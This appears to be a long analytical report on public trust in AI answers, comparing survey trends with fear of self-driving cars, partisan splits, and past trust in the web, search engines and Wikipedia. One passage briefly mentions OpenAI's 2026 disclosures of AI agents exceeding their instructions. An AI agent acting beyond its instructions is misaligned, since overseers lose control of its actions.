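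If each poll had a margin of error of 4 points, as AAA reported for its 2019 poll, the rise was between 4 and 16 points. Fear probably did rise, but the size of the crashes' effect depends on what fear would have done without them. If it would have stayed at 63%, the effect was 10 points. If it would have kept falling at the previous year's rate of 15 points a year, it would have reached 58% by April, and the effect was 15 points. If the December result was a fluke or a brief dip, and fear would have returned to 78% anyway, April's 73% was lower than expected and the crashes had no visible effect. AAA had no comparison question that could show which of these is right, and the two deaths happened too close together to separate their effects.

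Nine months later, AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) put fear at 71% and concluded that attitudes had not rebounded. The 2-point fall since April has a margin of error of about 6 points, so even if the 10-point rise is exact, the data fit anything from a half-life of four months to no recovery. The point estimate of the half-life is about 28 months, since 8 of the 10 points remained after nine months. In a fact sheet from the same month, AAA (2019) described Americans' fear as mostly unchanged over the years of the survey, which is consistent with the December 2017 figure being an outlier.

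| AAA poll | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust it | Afraid, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | | | |
| Early 2017 | 78% | | | |
| December 2017 | 63% | | | |
| April 2018 | 73% | 7% | 20% | 78% |
| January 2019 | 71% | | | |
| 2020 | 60% | 28% | 12% | 83% |
| 2021 | 54% | 32% | 14% | 79% |
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% | 79% |
| 2023 | 68% | 23% | 9% | 88% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 88% |
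| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% | 82% |

The 2020 figure for fear and the 2023 figure for "unsure" are 100% minus the shares for the other two answers. The remaining figures come from AAA (2020), Albany CEO's *AAA* (2021), Motor1's *Majority of Drivers Are Afraid of Autonomous Cars, Study Says* and InsideEVs.

People probably did not become less afraid of self-driving cars, even though the share who said they were afraid fell from 71% in 2019 to 54% in 2021 in AAA's later polls. Between April 2018 and 2020, the share who were unsure rose from 7% to 28%, while the share who would trust a self-driving car fell from 20% to 12%. If people had become less afraid, trust should have risen. The shift looks more like the result of a change in how AAA asked the question, such as an online form showing an "unsure" option that phone interviewers had not read out. Among people who gave an opinion, fear was no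 lower in 2020 or 2021 than a month after the crashes.

A separate survey also shows no recovery. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers roughly 2,000 drivers a year who know at least a little about the technology. Their comfort with robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars fell over the six years, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose.

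Fear rose most in 2023, from 55% to 68%. AAA's figures can't show what caused the rise. By 2025, fear was 6 points above its 2022 level, so slightly more than half of the rise had reversed in two years. Kelley Blue Book gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for the 2025 poll, which makes the speed of recovery very uncertain.

Public reaction to self-driving cars is an imperfect guide to trust in chatbots. A chatbot's wrong answer is seldom fatal, and fear of riding in a car is not an estimate of how often it makes mistakes. People also have less direct experience with the cars. Only 5% of American adults have ever ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), while about half use chatbots. Someone who reads about an AI blunder may be reassured by getting many good answers afterward, but most people who read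 about a crash have no rides of their own to reassure them. A shock to trust in AI answers may therefore fade faster than the fear of self-driving cars did, at least among chatbot users.

### Publicised AI failures

In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries called AI Overviews to searchers across the United States. Within days, people were sharing summaries that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. The episode is a test case with a clear date and a failure that was plainly about accuracy.

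The polls before and after the episode are too far apart to show whether it lowered trust. AP-NORC ran them in October 2023 and August 2024, with a change of wording and ten months of other AI news in between. If the episode had lowered trust by 8 points and the effect had a four-month half-life, about 5 points of the drop would have remained by August. AP-NORC measured a 3-point rise in doubt, give or take 6, which is consistent with either that drop or no effect.

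Conjointly's tracking survey comes closer to what the test requires, with a wave every two or three months on average. Its results stayed within a 9-point range, so a drop of well over 10 points that lasted for months is very unlikely. A smaller or shorter drop could have gone undetected. The question also covered all AI software, so someone could find Google's pizza advice ridiculous without changing their answer.

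The seven-country survey by Greussing and colleagues offers a possible comparison group. They questioned people in the summers of 2023 and 2024, and by the second summer Google had launched AI Overviews only in the United States. If Americans' trust in generative AI fell relative to the other six countries, that would be weak evidence of an effect, since the screenshots also spread abroad and each country's sample had only about 600 people. Average trust across all seven countries did not change, but American trust could still have fallen relative to the others.

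The effect on trust of the 2026 disclosures about misbehaving AI agents is even harder to test. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). They came out in batches, so there is no single date on which to base a before-and-after comparison of polls. AP-NORC's latest poll ended in August, before the October disclosures. In the same month, the Washington Post published its test of error-filled voter guides, which bears much more directly on whether AI answers are true.

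The disclosures might also have had no effect on trust in AI's answers. A person can worry about an agent exceeding its instructions and still expect a chatbot to get the date of an election right. Expected harm from AI rose substantially while doubt about its information was easing, which suggests that many people do separate the two kinds of concern.

An 8-point drop in trust in October 2026 with a four-month half-life would shrink to about 1.4 points by August 2027, when AP-NORC may repeat its question. Measuring the drop and how fast it fades would require asking the question in autumn 2026 and again that winter.

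## Whether trust is dividing by group

Average trust can stay the same while groups move in opposite directions. Suppose the public consists of two parties of equal size, and both expect 50 of 100 AI answers to be right. If one party's expectation rises to 60 and the other's falls to 40, the average is still 50, and a poll that reports only the average will show no change. Polarization is this movement of groups away from each other, whether or not the average changes.

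The simplest measure of it is the gap between the group averages, here 20 points. Another is the spread of individual answers, usually expressed as a standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and for two groups of equal size

total variance = variance within the groups + (gap / 2)²

If the standard deviation within each party is 20 points, the split raises the public's overall standard deviation from 20 to √(400 + 100) = 22.4. A large gap between parties therefore hardly changes the overall spread. The spread can also grow with no gap between parties, if half of each party comes to trust AI more and the other half less.

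The average calibration gap can also be zero while both parties are badly calibrated, and a general warning can't fix that. Suppose one party overtrusts an assistant by 15 points and the other undertrusts it by 15. A public warning that lowers everyone's trust by 10 points would leave the first party 5 points too high and the second 25 points too low. The average size of the error would still be 15 points.

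### Republicans and Democrats

Republicans and Democrats trusted AI information about equally in both March 2026 and a year earlier, when 21% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats told Quinnipiac University they could trust it most or almost all of the time. Over the year, the share who said they could "hardly ever" trust it stayed at 29% among Republicans and rose from 20% to 28% among Democrats, nearly closing a 9-point gap. The spread of individual answers didn't change, with a standard deviation of 0.77 in both polls on a scale from 0 ("hardly ever") to 3 ("almost all of the time").

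A poll of this size can miss a large change in the gap between two groups, because the change combines the sampling errors of four separate figures. If each party supplied about 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents, the margin of error for such a change is 9 or 10 points. If the gap widened by 5 points a year, the change would still be within the margin of error after one year.

Polls about political information show Republicans slightly more trusting of AI than Democrats, the opposite of what the quarrel over "woke AI" might suggest. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a June survey of 2,585 voters, 39% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats trusted AI to be accurate and unbiased about politics and current events. The 5-point gap is barely outside sampling error. (The news report says these people trusted AI "a great deal", but the label probably combines two answers, since 57% of voters chose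 "not very much" or "not at all", which would leave few in between.) According to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats would not be comfortable letting a chatbot help them decide how to vote in the midterms.

Party gaps are wider on questions about AI companies and AI's effects, and some have grown quickly. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans were not confident that American companies would develop AI responsibly, but two years earlier the parties did not differ meaningfully. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who said that the people leading AI development do not represent their interests rose in a year by 17 points among Democrats and 6 points among Republicans.

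| Question | Period | Republicans | Democrats | Gap, Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's answers** | | | | |
| Quinnipiac University: can trust AI information most or almost all of the time | Apr 2025 – Mar 2026 | 21% to 19% | 18% to 20% | −3 to +1 |
| Quinnipiac University: can hardly ever trust it | Apr 2025 – Mar 2026 | 29% to 29% | 20% to 28% | −9 to −1 |
| **Effects and companies** | | | | |
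| Quinnipiac University: more harm than good in daily life | Apr 2025 – Mar 2026 | 46% to 52% | 50% to 59% | +4 to +7 |
| Quinnipiac University: AI's leaders do not represent my interests | Apr 2025 – Mar 2026 | 29% to 35% | 37% to 54% | +8 to +19 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: negative impact on the US | Feb/Mar – June/July 2026 | 38% to 36% | 45% to 41% | +7 to +5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: oppose local data centers | Feb/Mar – June/July 2026 | 39% to 54% | 57% to 69% | +18 to +15 |
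| **Regulation** | | | | |
| Gottfried and colleagues: not confident that the government will regulate AI effectively | 2024 – Feb 2026 | 70% to 61% | 54% to 74% | −16 to +13 |

The Annenberg rows show that attitudes can change quickly without polarizing. Opposition to local data centers rose faster than any other AI attitude in the national polls, but it rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, so the parties ended up slightly closer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked about AI's effect on the accuracy of online news and information, and 57% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expected it to be negative. This was its closest question to whether AI is truthful, but someone worried about fake videos could give that answer and still believe what a chatbot says.

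Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison report on 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025, concluded that AI is not a polarized issue. About 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats considered it very or extremely risky for society. In their summary, 84% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats see benefits, but in their detailed table both figures are about 76%. The share of Republicans who see risks is also 84%, so the summary's figure for benefits is probably a copying error. Democrats were, however, more likely than Republicans to support federal funding for AI research, by 54% to 45%.

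Their conclusion fits the risks and benefits they asked about, but the later polls suggest it is becoming outdated for attitudes to the industry. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats thought their own opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. People remember their old opinions poorly, but the direction matches Quinnipiac's. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties are equally concerned about AI itself but divided over regulation. How divided Americans look over AI depends heavily on which aspect of it a pollster asks about.

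### Age, gender and experience

Trust differs more by age and by gender than by political party, and the age and gender gaps seem to be shrinking.

| Can trust AI information most or almost all of the time | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (born from 1997) | 30% | 26% |
| Baby Boomers (born 1946–1964) | 12% | 15% |
| Men | 28% | 24% |
| Women | 15% | 17% |
| Know "a great deal" about AI | 39% | 25% |
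| Know "hardly anything" about AI | 7% | 12% |

In these Quinnipiac University figures, the gap between Gen Z and Baby Boomers fell from 18 points to 11, and the gap between men and women fell from 13 to 7. The margin of error on the change is about 7 points for the gender gap and larger for the generational gap, so either change could be noise. The gap between people who feel they know the most and the least about AI fell from 32 points to 13, a drop larger than its margin of error of about 13 points. But with several gaps to compare, one change is fairly likely to exceed its margin by chance.

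The trust gaps between groups could plausibly narrow as AI spreads beyond enthusiasts, because the people who feel they know a lot about it, or who belong to the groups that adopted it first, become more like everyone else. This composition effect could shrink the gaps without anyone changing their mind. The gender gap in chatbot use closed over about the same time.

Trust also differs widely between frequent users and non-users. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 43% of people who used AI tools very often trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, compared with 11% of people who never used them. In 2026 Quinnipiac broke the answers down by knowledge of AI instead, so its polls can't show whether the gap by use has changed.

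Young Americans trust AI's answers more than older Americans do and use chatbots the most, but they also expect the most harm from AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over, while 48% of the younger group and 35% of the older group expected AI to have a negative effect on society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a larger gap in expectations about online news and information, with 63% of people under 30 and 43% of those 65 and over expecting AI to harm its accuracy.

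These views are compatible, since a student can find that a chatbot is usually right about chemistry and also see more and more fakes on social media. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 38% of Gen Z had shared a video that they later learned was AI-generated, compared with 18% of Baby Boomers. A pollster who asked young people whether AI is bad for the truth to measure their trust in chatbots would therefore get the age gap backwards.

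It is unclear whether young people are becoming more pessimistic about AI relative to older people. The share of Gen Z who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 13 points in a year, compared with 7 points among Baby Boomers. But in the four months between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, the share of people under 30 who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 53% to 47%, while among those 65 and over it fell from 32% to 30%.

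Much less is known about gaps between countries. The diverging trends that Greussing and colleagues found in Israel and South Korea rest on small samples, and no survey repeats the same question about AI's accuracy in several countries often enough to estimate a rate of change.

### What could drive groups apart

Political leaders can tell their supporters whom to believe. President Trump has called AI "woke" and signed an order against such AI in government, and some prominent Democrats have warned that AI reproduces racial and gender bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of such attacks. In the study, 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves, had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which argued for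 the economists' position.

Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The stronger version added a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party, Donald Trump for Democrats and Nancy Pelosi for Republicans. The conversation then changed participants' minds 28% less than it did in a control group that read nothing (95% interval 16% to 40%). In the control group, 34% completely reversed their view, compared with 22% after the stronger message. Warned participants wrote more and argued more in the transcripts, so the smaller effect was not simply due to inattention.

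General trust in AI chatbots to provide reliable information fell much less, by about 0.1 standard deviations. If people's estimates of AI's accuracy have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a drop of about 2 points. A message that reached only one party would therefore open a gap of that size, too small for an ordinary poll to detect. Leaders repeat their messages, so the effects might add up, but the experiment measured trust only minutes after a single message. The message also had about the same effect on both parties, so attacks from both sides could lower everyone's trust without dividing the parties.

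People may also judge the slant for themselves. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports how 10,007 Americans judged anonymous answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, OpenAI's the most and Google's Gemini models the least. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study with 7,434 participants, found that liberals approved of the models' default answers more than conservatives did, except for those from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

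Perceived slant does not determine trust in facts, since Republicans trust AI information at least as much as Democrats do, even about politics. One reason may be that the slant studies used contested political issues, while most people mostly ask chatbots about other things. A Republican who dislikes a chatbot's answer on abortion may still be satisfied with its recipes. Developers can also reduce perceived slant by instructing a model to be neutral, which the Polarization Research Lab found made its answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans.

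People can also trust AI less when a chatbot's politics surprise them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked to chatbots that presented themselves as members of a political group. Participants' trust in AI was lower when a chatbot took a stance they did not expect from its group than when a chatbot from their own side agreed with them. This analysis was not planned in advance, but it suggests that a company could gain users' trust by having its chatbot agree with them, which would raise perceived accuracy without making the answers more accurate.

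Finally, Republicans and Democrats could choose different AI products. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites preliminary evidence that Republicans on the social network X tend to ask Grok, rather than the more neutral Perplexity, to check facts. There is little room for such sorting nationally so far. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, no more than about one in ten used Grok, and the two parties used chatbots at almost the same rate.

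Sorting might not split trust much even if it happened. He and colleagues had 705 Americans rate political news headlines, then check them with chatbots that could search only left-leaning or only right-leaning news outlets. Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell whichever chatbot people used. The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines far from the participant's views. People also followed the chatbots' wrong answers, so a partisan chatbot that made more mistakes would probably mislead both users who share its politics and users who don't.

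But if the parties used different AI products, their calibration could differ even if they trusted AI equally. Suppose both expect 85 of 100 answers to be right, but one party's product gets 90 right and the other's gets 80. The first party undertrusts by 5 points and the second overtrusts by 5, yet a poll of trust would show no difference. In the voting test by de la Fuente and colleagues, the best and worst chatbots were 28 points apart.

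### A source that changed sides

The party split in trust can change quickly, as it has for information from federal agencies. AP-NORC asked people how much they trusted these agencies for information about the government, and counted everyone who reported at least a moderate amount.

| At least moderate trust in federal agencies' information | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
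| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |
| Gap, Democrats minus Republicans | +8 | +46 | −8 |

Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans' trust rose by 23 points and Democrats' fell by 31, so the gap between them swung by 54 points, or 27 a year. The two parties' average fell only from 49% to 45%. By comparison, doubt about AI information, the fastest-moving measure of trust in AI, fell by 7.5 points a year.

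The obvious explanation is the change of president in January 2025. Republican trust was almost the same in 2020 and 2026, both under Trump, and much lower in between under Joe Biden. A 76-year-old Republican from Idaho told Fortune (2026) that he had more confidence in the federal government than he'd had in years. Democratic trust is harder to explain this way, because it was 15 points lower in 2026 than in 2020. Something about Trump's second term other than his party must have lowered it further.

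People seem to think the president shapes federal information more than agency employees do. In 2026, 55% told AP-NORC that the president's political beliefs had a great deal or quite a bit of influence on what the federal government publishes, while 26% said the same of agency employees' beliefs. Trust in government information doesn't divide by party on every subject. Fortune reported that about six in ten Republicans, Democrats and independents alike had little or no trust in the government's information on vaccines.

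### Could AI acquire an owner?

For AI as a whole to change sides like this, most people would have to see it as belonging to one party. That seems unlikely soon. Several competing companies make chatbots, and no election transfers control of them on a known date. People can also check a chatbot's answers against their own experience far more easily than a government inflation figure, and half the country now has experience with chatbots. Confidence that the government will regulate AI swung 29 points in two years, but that looks more like a judgment about who runs the government than about AI.

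Trust in AI answers could divide by party because of who owns and runs the companies. Their chief executives are public figures, and both the companies and their executives give money to political campaigns. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, a short text and a photograph persuaded more people that ChatGPT was on the other side politically. Most people in the control group had no strong opinion about its politics, so many could still be persuaded to form one. Distrust of the companies has already begun to divide by party, and trust in the answers could follow if people came to believe that the owners decide what the answers say. *AI's Political Architecture* points out that executives do largely decide the ideological direction of their models, and that the result could be healthy competition between differing views or a media system run by billionaires.

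A party label is much more plausible for a single product than for AI in general. Grok is the most likely candidate, since Musk has publicly attacked other models for left-wing bias. ChatGPT is harder to label, partly because it adjusts its answers to a user's apparent politics, as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found. Republicans and Democrats could therefore each come to regard their own version as fair. The paper also found, however, that ChatGPT's answers to users it knows nothing about are closest to those it gives left-leaning users.

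If Democrats and Republicans came to trust different chatbots, a general question about trust in "AI" would not reveal it, because each party would answer with a different chatbot in mind. Pollsters would have to ask about ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok by name and publish the answers by party. With samples like Quinnipiac's, a partisan gap that opened as fast as the one in trust in federal agencies would be clear within about five months, while a gap growing by 5 points a year would take about two years to detect.

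## How trust in the web, search engines and Wikipedia changed

Polls about trust in AI answers go back only to 2023, so they can't show how far that trust moves in a decade. Researchers have asked Americans about the web and search engines since the early 2000s, and Wikipedia has existed since 2001. All three were once new and doubtful sources and are now ordinary ways to look things up.

### The web

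The longest series comes from the Center for the Digital Future, which started at the University of California, Los Angeles, and is now at the University of Southern California. The center asks internet users whether all, most, about half, a small portion or none of the information online is reliable. These answers describe a share of the information, so they come closer to perceived accuracy than answers such as "somewhat confident" do.

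The share of users who answered "most" or "all" was 55% in 2000 and 58% in 2001 (InternetNews, *Study*), and had dropped to 50% by 2003 (MediaPost, *Web Surfers Increasingly Skeptical Of Information On Internet*). The Center for the Digital Future's *2017 Digital Future Report* (2017) gives the figures for 2014 to 2016, and its *How much of the information on the Internet overall is generally reliable* (2019) gives the 2018 figure. The Center's director, Jeffrey Cole, gives the figures for 2009 and 2020 in *Trust in online information* (2024) and writes that trust has stayed at its 2020 level since.

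| Year | Most or all online information is reliable | Change per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 55% | |
| 2001 | 58% | +3 |
| 2002 | 53% | −5 |
| 2003 | 50% | −3 |
| 2009 | 40% | −2 |
| 2014 | 43% | +1 |
| 2015 | 40% | −3 |
| 2016 | 37% | −3 |
| 2018 | 32% | −2 |
| 2020 | 25% | −4 |

Trust fell by 30 points in 20 years, an average of 1.5 points a year, but the pace varied a lot. Cole writes that in 2006 trust was almost back at its 2001 level. If that means about 55%, trust then fell by about 5 points a year until 2009 and hardly moved for the next six years.

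Sampling error accounts for some of the unevenness. CBS News reported that the 2002 survey covered 2,000 households, and about 71% of Americans were online, so the sample included roughly 1,400 users. A change between two samples of that size has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, and the drop from 2001 to 2002 is the only one-year change that clearly exceeds it. The survey's methods also changed. In 2008 the Center began interviewing another member of a household when the person it had chosen was unavailable, and in 2010 it began sending people with internet access to a web survey. The steep fall before 2009 overlaps with the 2008 change.

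Perceived accuracy fell more slowly than the share who answered "most" or "all". If "most" counts as 75, "about half" as 50 and "a small portion" as 25, the average was about 63 in 2001 and 50 in 2020, a fall of 0.7 points a year. Someone who moves from "most" to "about half" leaves the trusting group but lowers their estimate by only 25 points. On a similar scale, the perceived accuracy of AI chat results rose by about 3 points a year between 2024 and 2026, roughly four times as fast, though over a much shorter period.

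Cole has offered two explanations for the early decline. At the time, MediaPost reported him saying that people had learned from experience not to believe everything they read on the web. Many users had been beginners. Pew Research Center found that in November 1998, 46% of users had first gone online within the previous year. Two decades later, Cole suggested that trust fell because a more diverse population had come online.

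New users can account for only a small part of the fall. About 71% of Americans were online in 2002 and a little over 90% in 2016, so about 78% of 2016 users had already been online in 2002, ignoring births and deaths. Suppose trust among these people stayed at 53% and trust among newcomers was 32%, the share of people still offline in 2016 who considered most or all online information reliable. Average trust among users would then have been 48%. It was actually 37%, so newcomers explain about 5 of the 16 points lost. Even if no newcomers had trusted the web, the average would have been 41%.

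A change in what people read online could explain more. Suppose people believe 70% of what news and reference sites tell them and 20% of what strangers post. If posts by strangers grow from a tenth of their reading to half, the share they believe drops from 65% to 45%, although they trust each kind of source as much as before. In its 2017 report, the Center mainly blamed social media. Only 11% of users thought most or all information on social networking sites was reliable, compared with 74% for government websites. Trust in what individuals post had stayed between 14% and 17% since 2006, which fits this explanation. But trust in the websites people visit regularly fell from 83% in 2007 to 66% in 2016, and trust in the websites of established media fell too, so people also became more doubtful of sources they already knew.

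Nobody can say whether the public became better calibrated about the web as a result, because there is no agreed figure for *a*. The accuracy of "online information" depends on which pages count. If the web became less accurate over those 20 years, some or all of the loss of trust was justified.

Trust in the internet fell while its use grew. CJR (2010) reported that Americans' weekly internet use had doubled since 2000 and that the number of homes with broadband had increased eightfold. People evidently kept using a source they trusted less each year, presumably because it was convenient and they could choose which parts to believe.

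### Search engines

Search engines also spread quickly. According to Pew Research Center, 52% of all Americans used one in January 2002 and 73% in February 2012, an increase of about 2 points a year.

Users' opinions of search engines hardly changed between 2004 and 2012. In Fallows (2005), *Search Engine Users*, a Pew report on a telephone survey from May and June 2004, 68% of people who used search engines considered them a fair and unbiased source of information. In Pew Research Center's *Search Engine Use 2012* (2012), 66% did. That is a fall of 0.3 percentage points a year, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points if the two surveys were equally precise.

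In its 2012 survey, Pew asked about accuracy separately from fairness. Of search engine users, 28% said all or almost all of the information in the results was accurate or trustworthy, and another 45% said most of it was. More than half thought the quality of the results had improved over time, while 4% thought it had got worse. So people can notice a product getting better without becoming more likely to call it fair.

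In the survey by the Center for the Digital Future, trust in search engines fell sharply and then levelled off. The share of users who thought that most or all of the information from search engines was reliable and accurate was 64% in 2006, according to the Center's 2017 report. Search Engine Land's *Center For The Digital Future* gives 62% for 2006 and 51% for the following survey. The share was 50% in 2015 and 52% in 2016. Trust fell by an average of 1.2 points a year over the ten years, but it dropped 11 to 13 points between the first two surveys and barely changed afterwards. A straight line through the first two surveys would have put trust at zero within five years.

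Pew's 73% and the Center's figure of about 50% cannot both measure trust in search results. Pew asked about the information people get when they search, while the Center asked about information "provided by" search engines and offered "about half" as an answer choice. The gap of more than 20 points is larger than the total change in either series.

Frequent searchers were slightly more sceptical. In Fallows' survey, 64% of people who searched at least daily considered search engines fair and unbiased, compared with 71% of those who searched less often. Between 2004 and 2012, the share of searchers who searched at least daily rose from 35% to 54%. If opinions within each group had stayed the same, this shift alone would have lowered the overall share who considered search engines fair by 1.3 points, which is most of the small fall that Pew observed. With AI, by contrast, frequent users trust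 the answers more.

The trust that Fallows measured also rested on ignorance. Only 38% of searchers knew that search engines mixed paid and unpaid results, and 18% said they could always tell which were which. Yet 45% said they would stop using search engines that weren't clear about paid results. The share of online adults who used search engines rose from 84% to 91%, which suggests that not many people carried out this threat as they learned about the practice.

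Trust in search may have weakened later in the decade. MediaPost's *Trust In Media, Social Platforms Dips, Traditional Journalism Rises* reports that trust in social media and search engines was at a six-year low in a 2018 survey by the public relations firm Edelman. The Reuters Institute (2018) found that 34% of people across all the countries it surveyed trusted the news they found through search, compared with 44% for news in general. Neither question matches Pew's or the Center's, so the results can't be combined into one series.

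### Clicking on the top result

People's clicks show how much they rely on a search engine's judgment, regardless of what they tell pollsters. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked the eye movements of American college students as they used Google for ten search tasks. One group saw Google's results in their normal order, another saw the first two results swapped, and a third saw all ten results in reverse order.

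The students strongly favoured links near the top of the page, even when the links' descriptions were less relevant to the task. Those who saw the altered pages examined them more closely but were less successful at the tasks. They sensed a problem but could not fully correct for it, much as people can doubt a chatbot's answer without knowing the right one.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in April 2016 with 25 students at a German university (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). The first result received up to 80% of the first clicks in the normal order, about 55% when it swapped places with the second, and about 50% when the order was reversed and it appeared last. Students looked at the reversed page for 38 seconds on average, compared with 17 seconds for the normal one. In the statistical analysis, relevance affected clicks far more than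 position did.

The ranking still had some influence on clicks. Nobody who saw the normal page clicked any of the results Google ranked sixth to tenth, but when the researchers moved those results to the top, each received up to 10% of the clicks.

This is weak evidence that people came to rely less on Google's ranking in the decade between the experiments. Each group in the German study had only about eight people, and most were studying library science or related subjects, which may have included training in web search. Pan and colleagues had five outside judges rate the relevance of the results, but the German students rated the results themselves after each task, so some may have rated a link as relevant because they had clicked on it.

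### Wikipedia against Britannica

Wikipedia is the only one of the three cases with a well-known test of its accuracy. In December 2005, the journal *Nature* reported a comparison of Wikipedia with the online *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Its news staff sent 50 pairs of entries on scientific subjects to experts, who didn't know which encyclopedia each entry came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. They also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept.

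Nature concluded that the difference in accuracy was "not particularly great", while Britannica pointed out that Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. Both descriptions fit the data. If an entry contained 100 claims and every inaccuracy were a false claim, Wikipedia would be right about 96% of the time and Britannica about 97%. Nature's figures can't be turned into a value for *a*, because Nature did not count the claims and its inaccuracies included omissions, which aren't false claims.

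The sample was also too small to settle which encyclopedia was more accurate. If errors occurred independently, the difference of 39 errors would have a margin of error of about 33. But errors cluster in bad entries, so the true margin is wider. The entry on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev had 19 errors in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica, which accounts for more than a quarter of the difference.

In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopædia Britannica demanded a retraction from Nature. It objected that one reviewer had received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and had criticised it for omissions, while another had received passages from two articles joined together. Britannica also said that some texts came from its yearbook or its encyclopedia for students, and that Nature had not checked whether its reviewers were right. One reviewer had marked "Crotone", the preferred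 spelling of an Italian town's name, as an error.

Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. It acknowledged that some reviewers might have been wrong, but argued that their mistakes would not favour either encyclopedia because they didn't know the source of each text. It had used excerpts from both to make the lengths comparable, and it noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

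Blind review protects the comparison from prejudice against Wikipedia, but not from the effects of using excerpts. Shortening an article creates omissions that aren't in the full version, which would hurt whichever encyclopedia had more long articles. The dispute is about how many of the reported errors were real. If the reviewers were wrong on every point Britannica disputed, Britannica had at least 62 real errors, and Wikipedia's 162 would be up to 2.6 times as many. But nobody defended Wikipedia's entries line by line, as Britannica did its own. If the reviewers were wrong equally often about both, the ratio stays at 1.3.

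Later research on Wikipedia's accuracy does not establish a trend. *Reliability of Wikipedia*, a copy of Wikipedia's own article on the subject, lists studies from 2011, 2012 and 2014 in medical journals that raised concerns about how readable its articles were. Readability doesn't measure the number of errors, so these studies can't be combined with Nature's to show how fast Wikipedia improved. Its size is better documented. It grew from about 3.7 million articles in 2005 to over 66 million by December 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*.

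### Public trust in Wikipedia

Many people remember Wikipedia as a site that teachers once warned against and everyone now trusts, and some of this is on record. The history department of Middlebury College in Vermont barred students from citing Wikipedia in 2007, and the International Business Times still described it as "demonized by educators" in 2014. In 2018, YouTube announced that it would show text from Wikipedia beside videos about conspiracy theories. But these are the decisions and impressions of particular institutions, and they don't show how many people changed their minds, or when.

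The best measure of public opinion on Wikipedia is a single YouGov survey from August 2014. It found that 67% of British adults had at least a fair amount of trust in Wikipedia's accuracy, compared with 83% for Britannica. The gap in strong trust was much larger, with 7% for Wikipedia and 38% for Britannica. About half of the British public had used Wikipedia for research.

A result from the same research that was more favourable to Wikipedia received more attention. Tech Xplore's *Britons trust Wikipedia 'more than the news'* (2014) reports that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told a conference that British people trusted it more than the news. He was comparing the 64% who trusted Wikipedia's authors to tell the truth with the 61% who trusted BBC journalists, a difference that YouGov itself called insignificant. The BBC figure also came from a survey ten months earlier. Wikipedia did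 have a clear lead over newspaper journalists, since only 45% trusted even those on papers such as The Times and The Guardian.

The average rise in trust since a source's launch mostly measures how fast people heard of it and formed a first opinion. Trust in Wikipedia rose from zero at its launch in January 2001, when nobody had heard of it, to 67% by August 2014, or about 5 points a year. Similarly, trust in AI chatbots started from zero when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and eleven months later 38% of Americans were at least somewhat confident in the chatbots' information. Neither figure measures how fast people who already had an opinion revised it.

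### How well the analogy holds

Wikipedia differs from a chatbot in ways that should affect how trust develops. Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article sees the same text, with footnotes and a public edit history. After Nature's test, Wikipedia and Britannica both corrected some of their entries, and later readers saw the corrected versions. A chatbot gives its answer to one person, often in wording that nobody else will see, and other users can't correct a mistake in it. Critics can test chatbots, but their findings soon go out of date because developers replace the models every few months.

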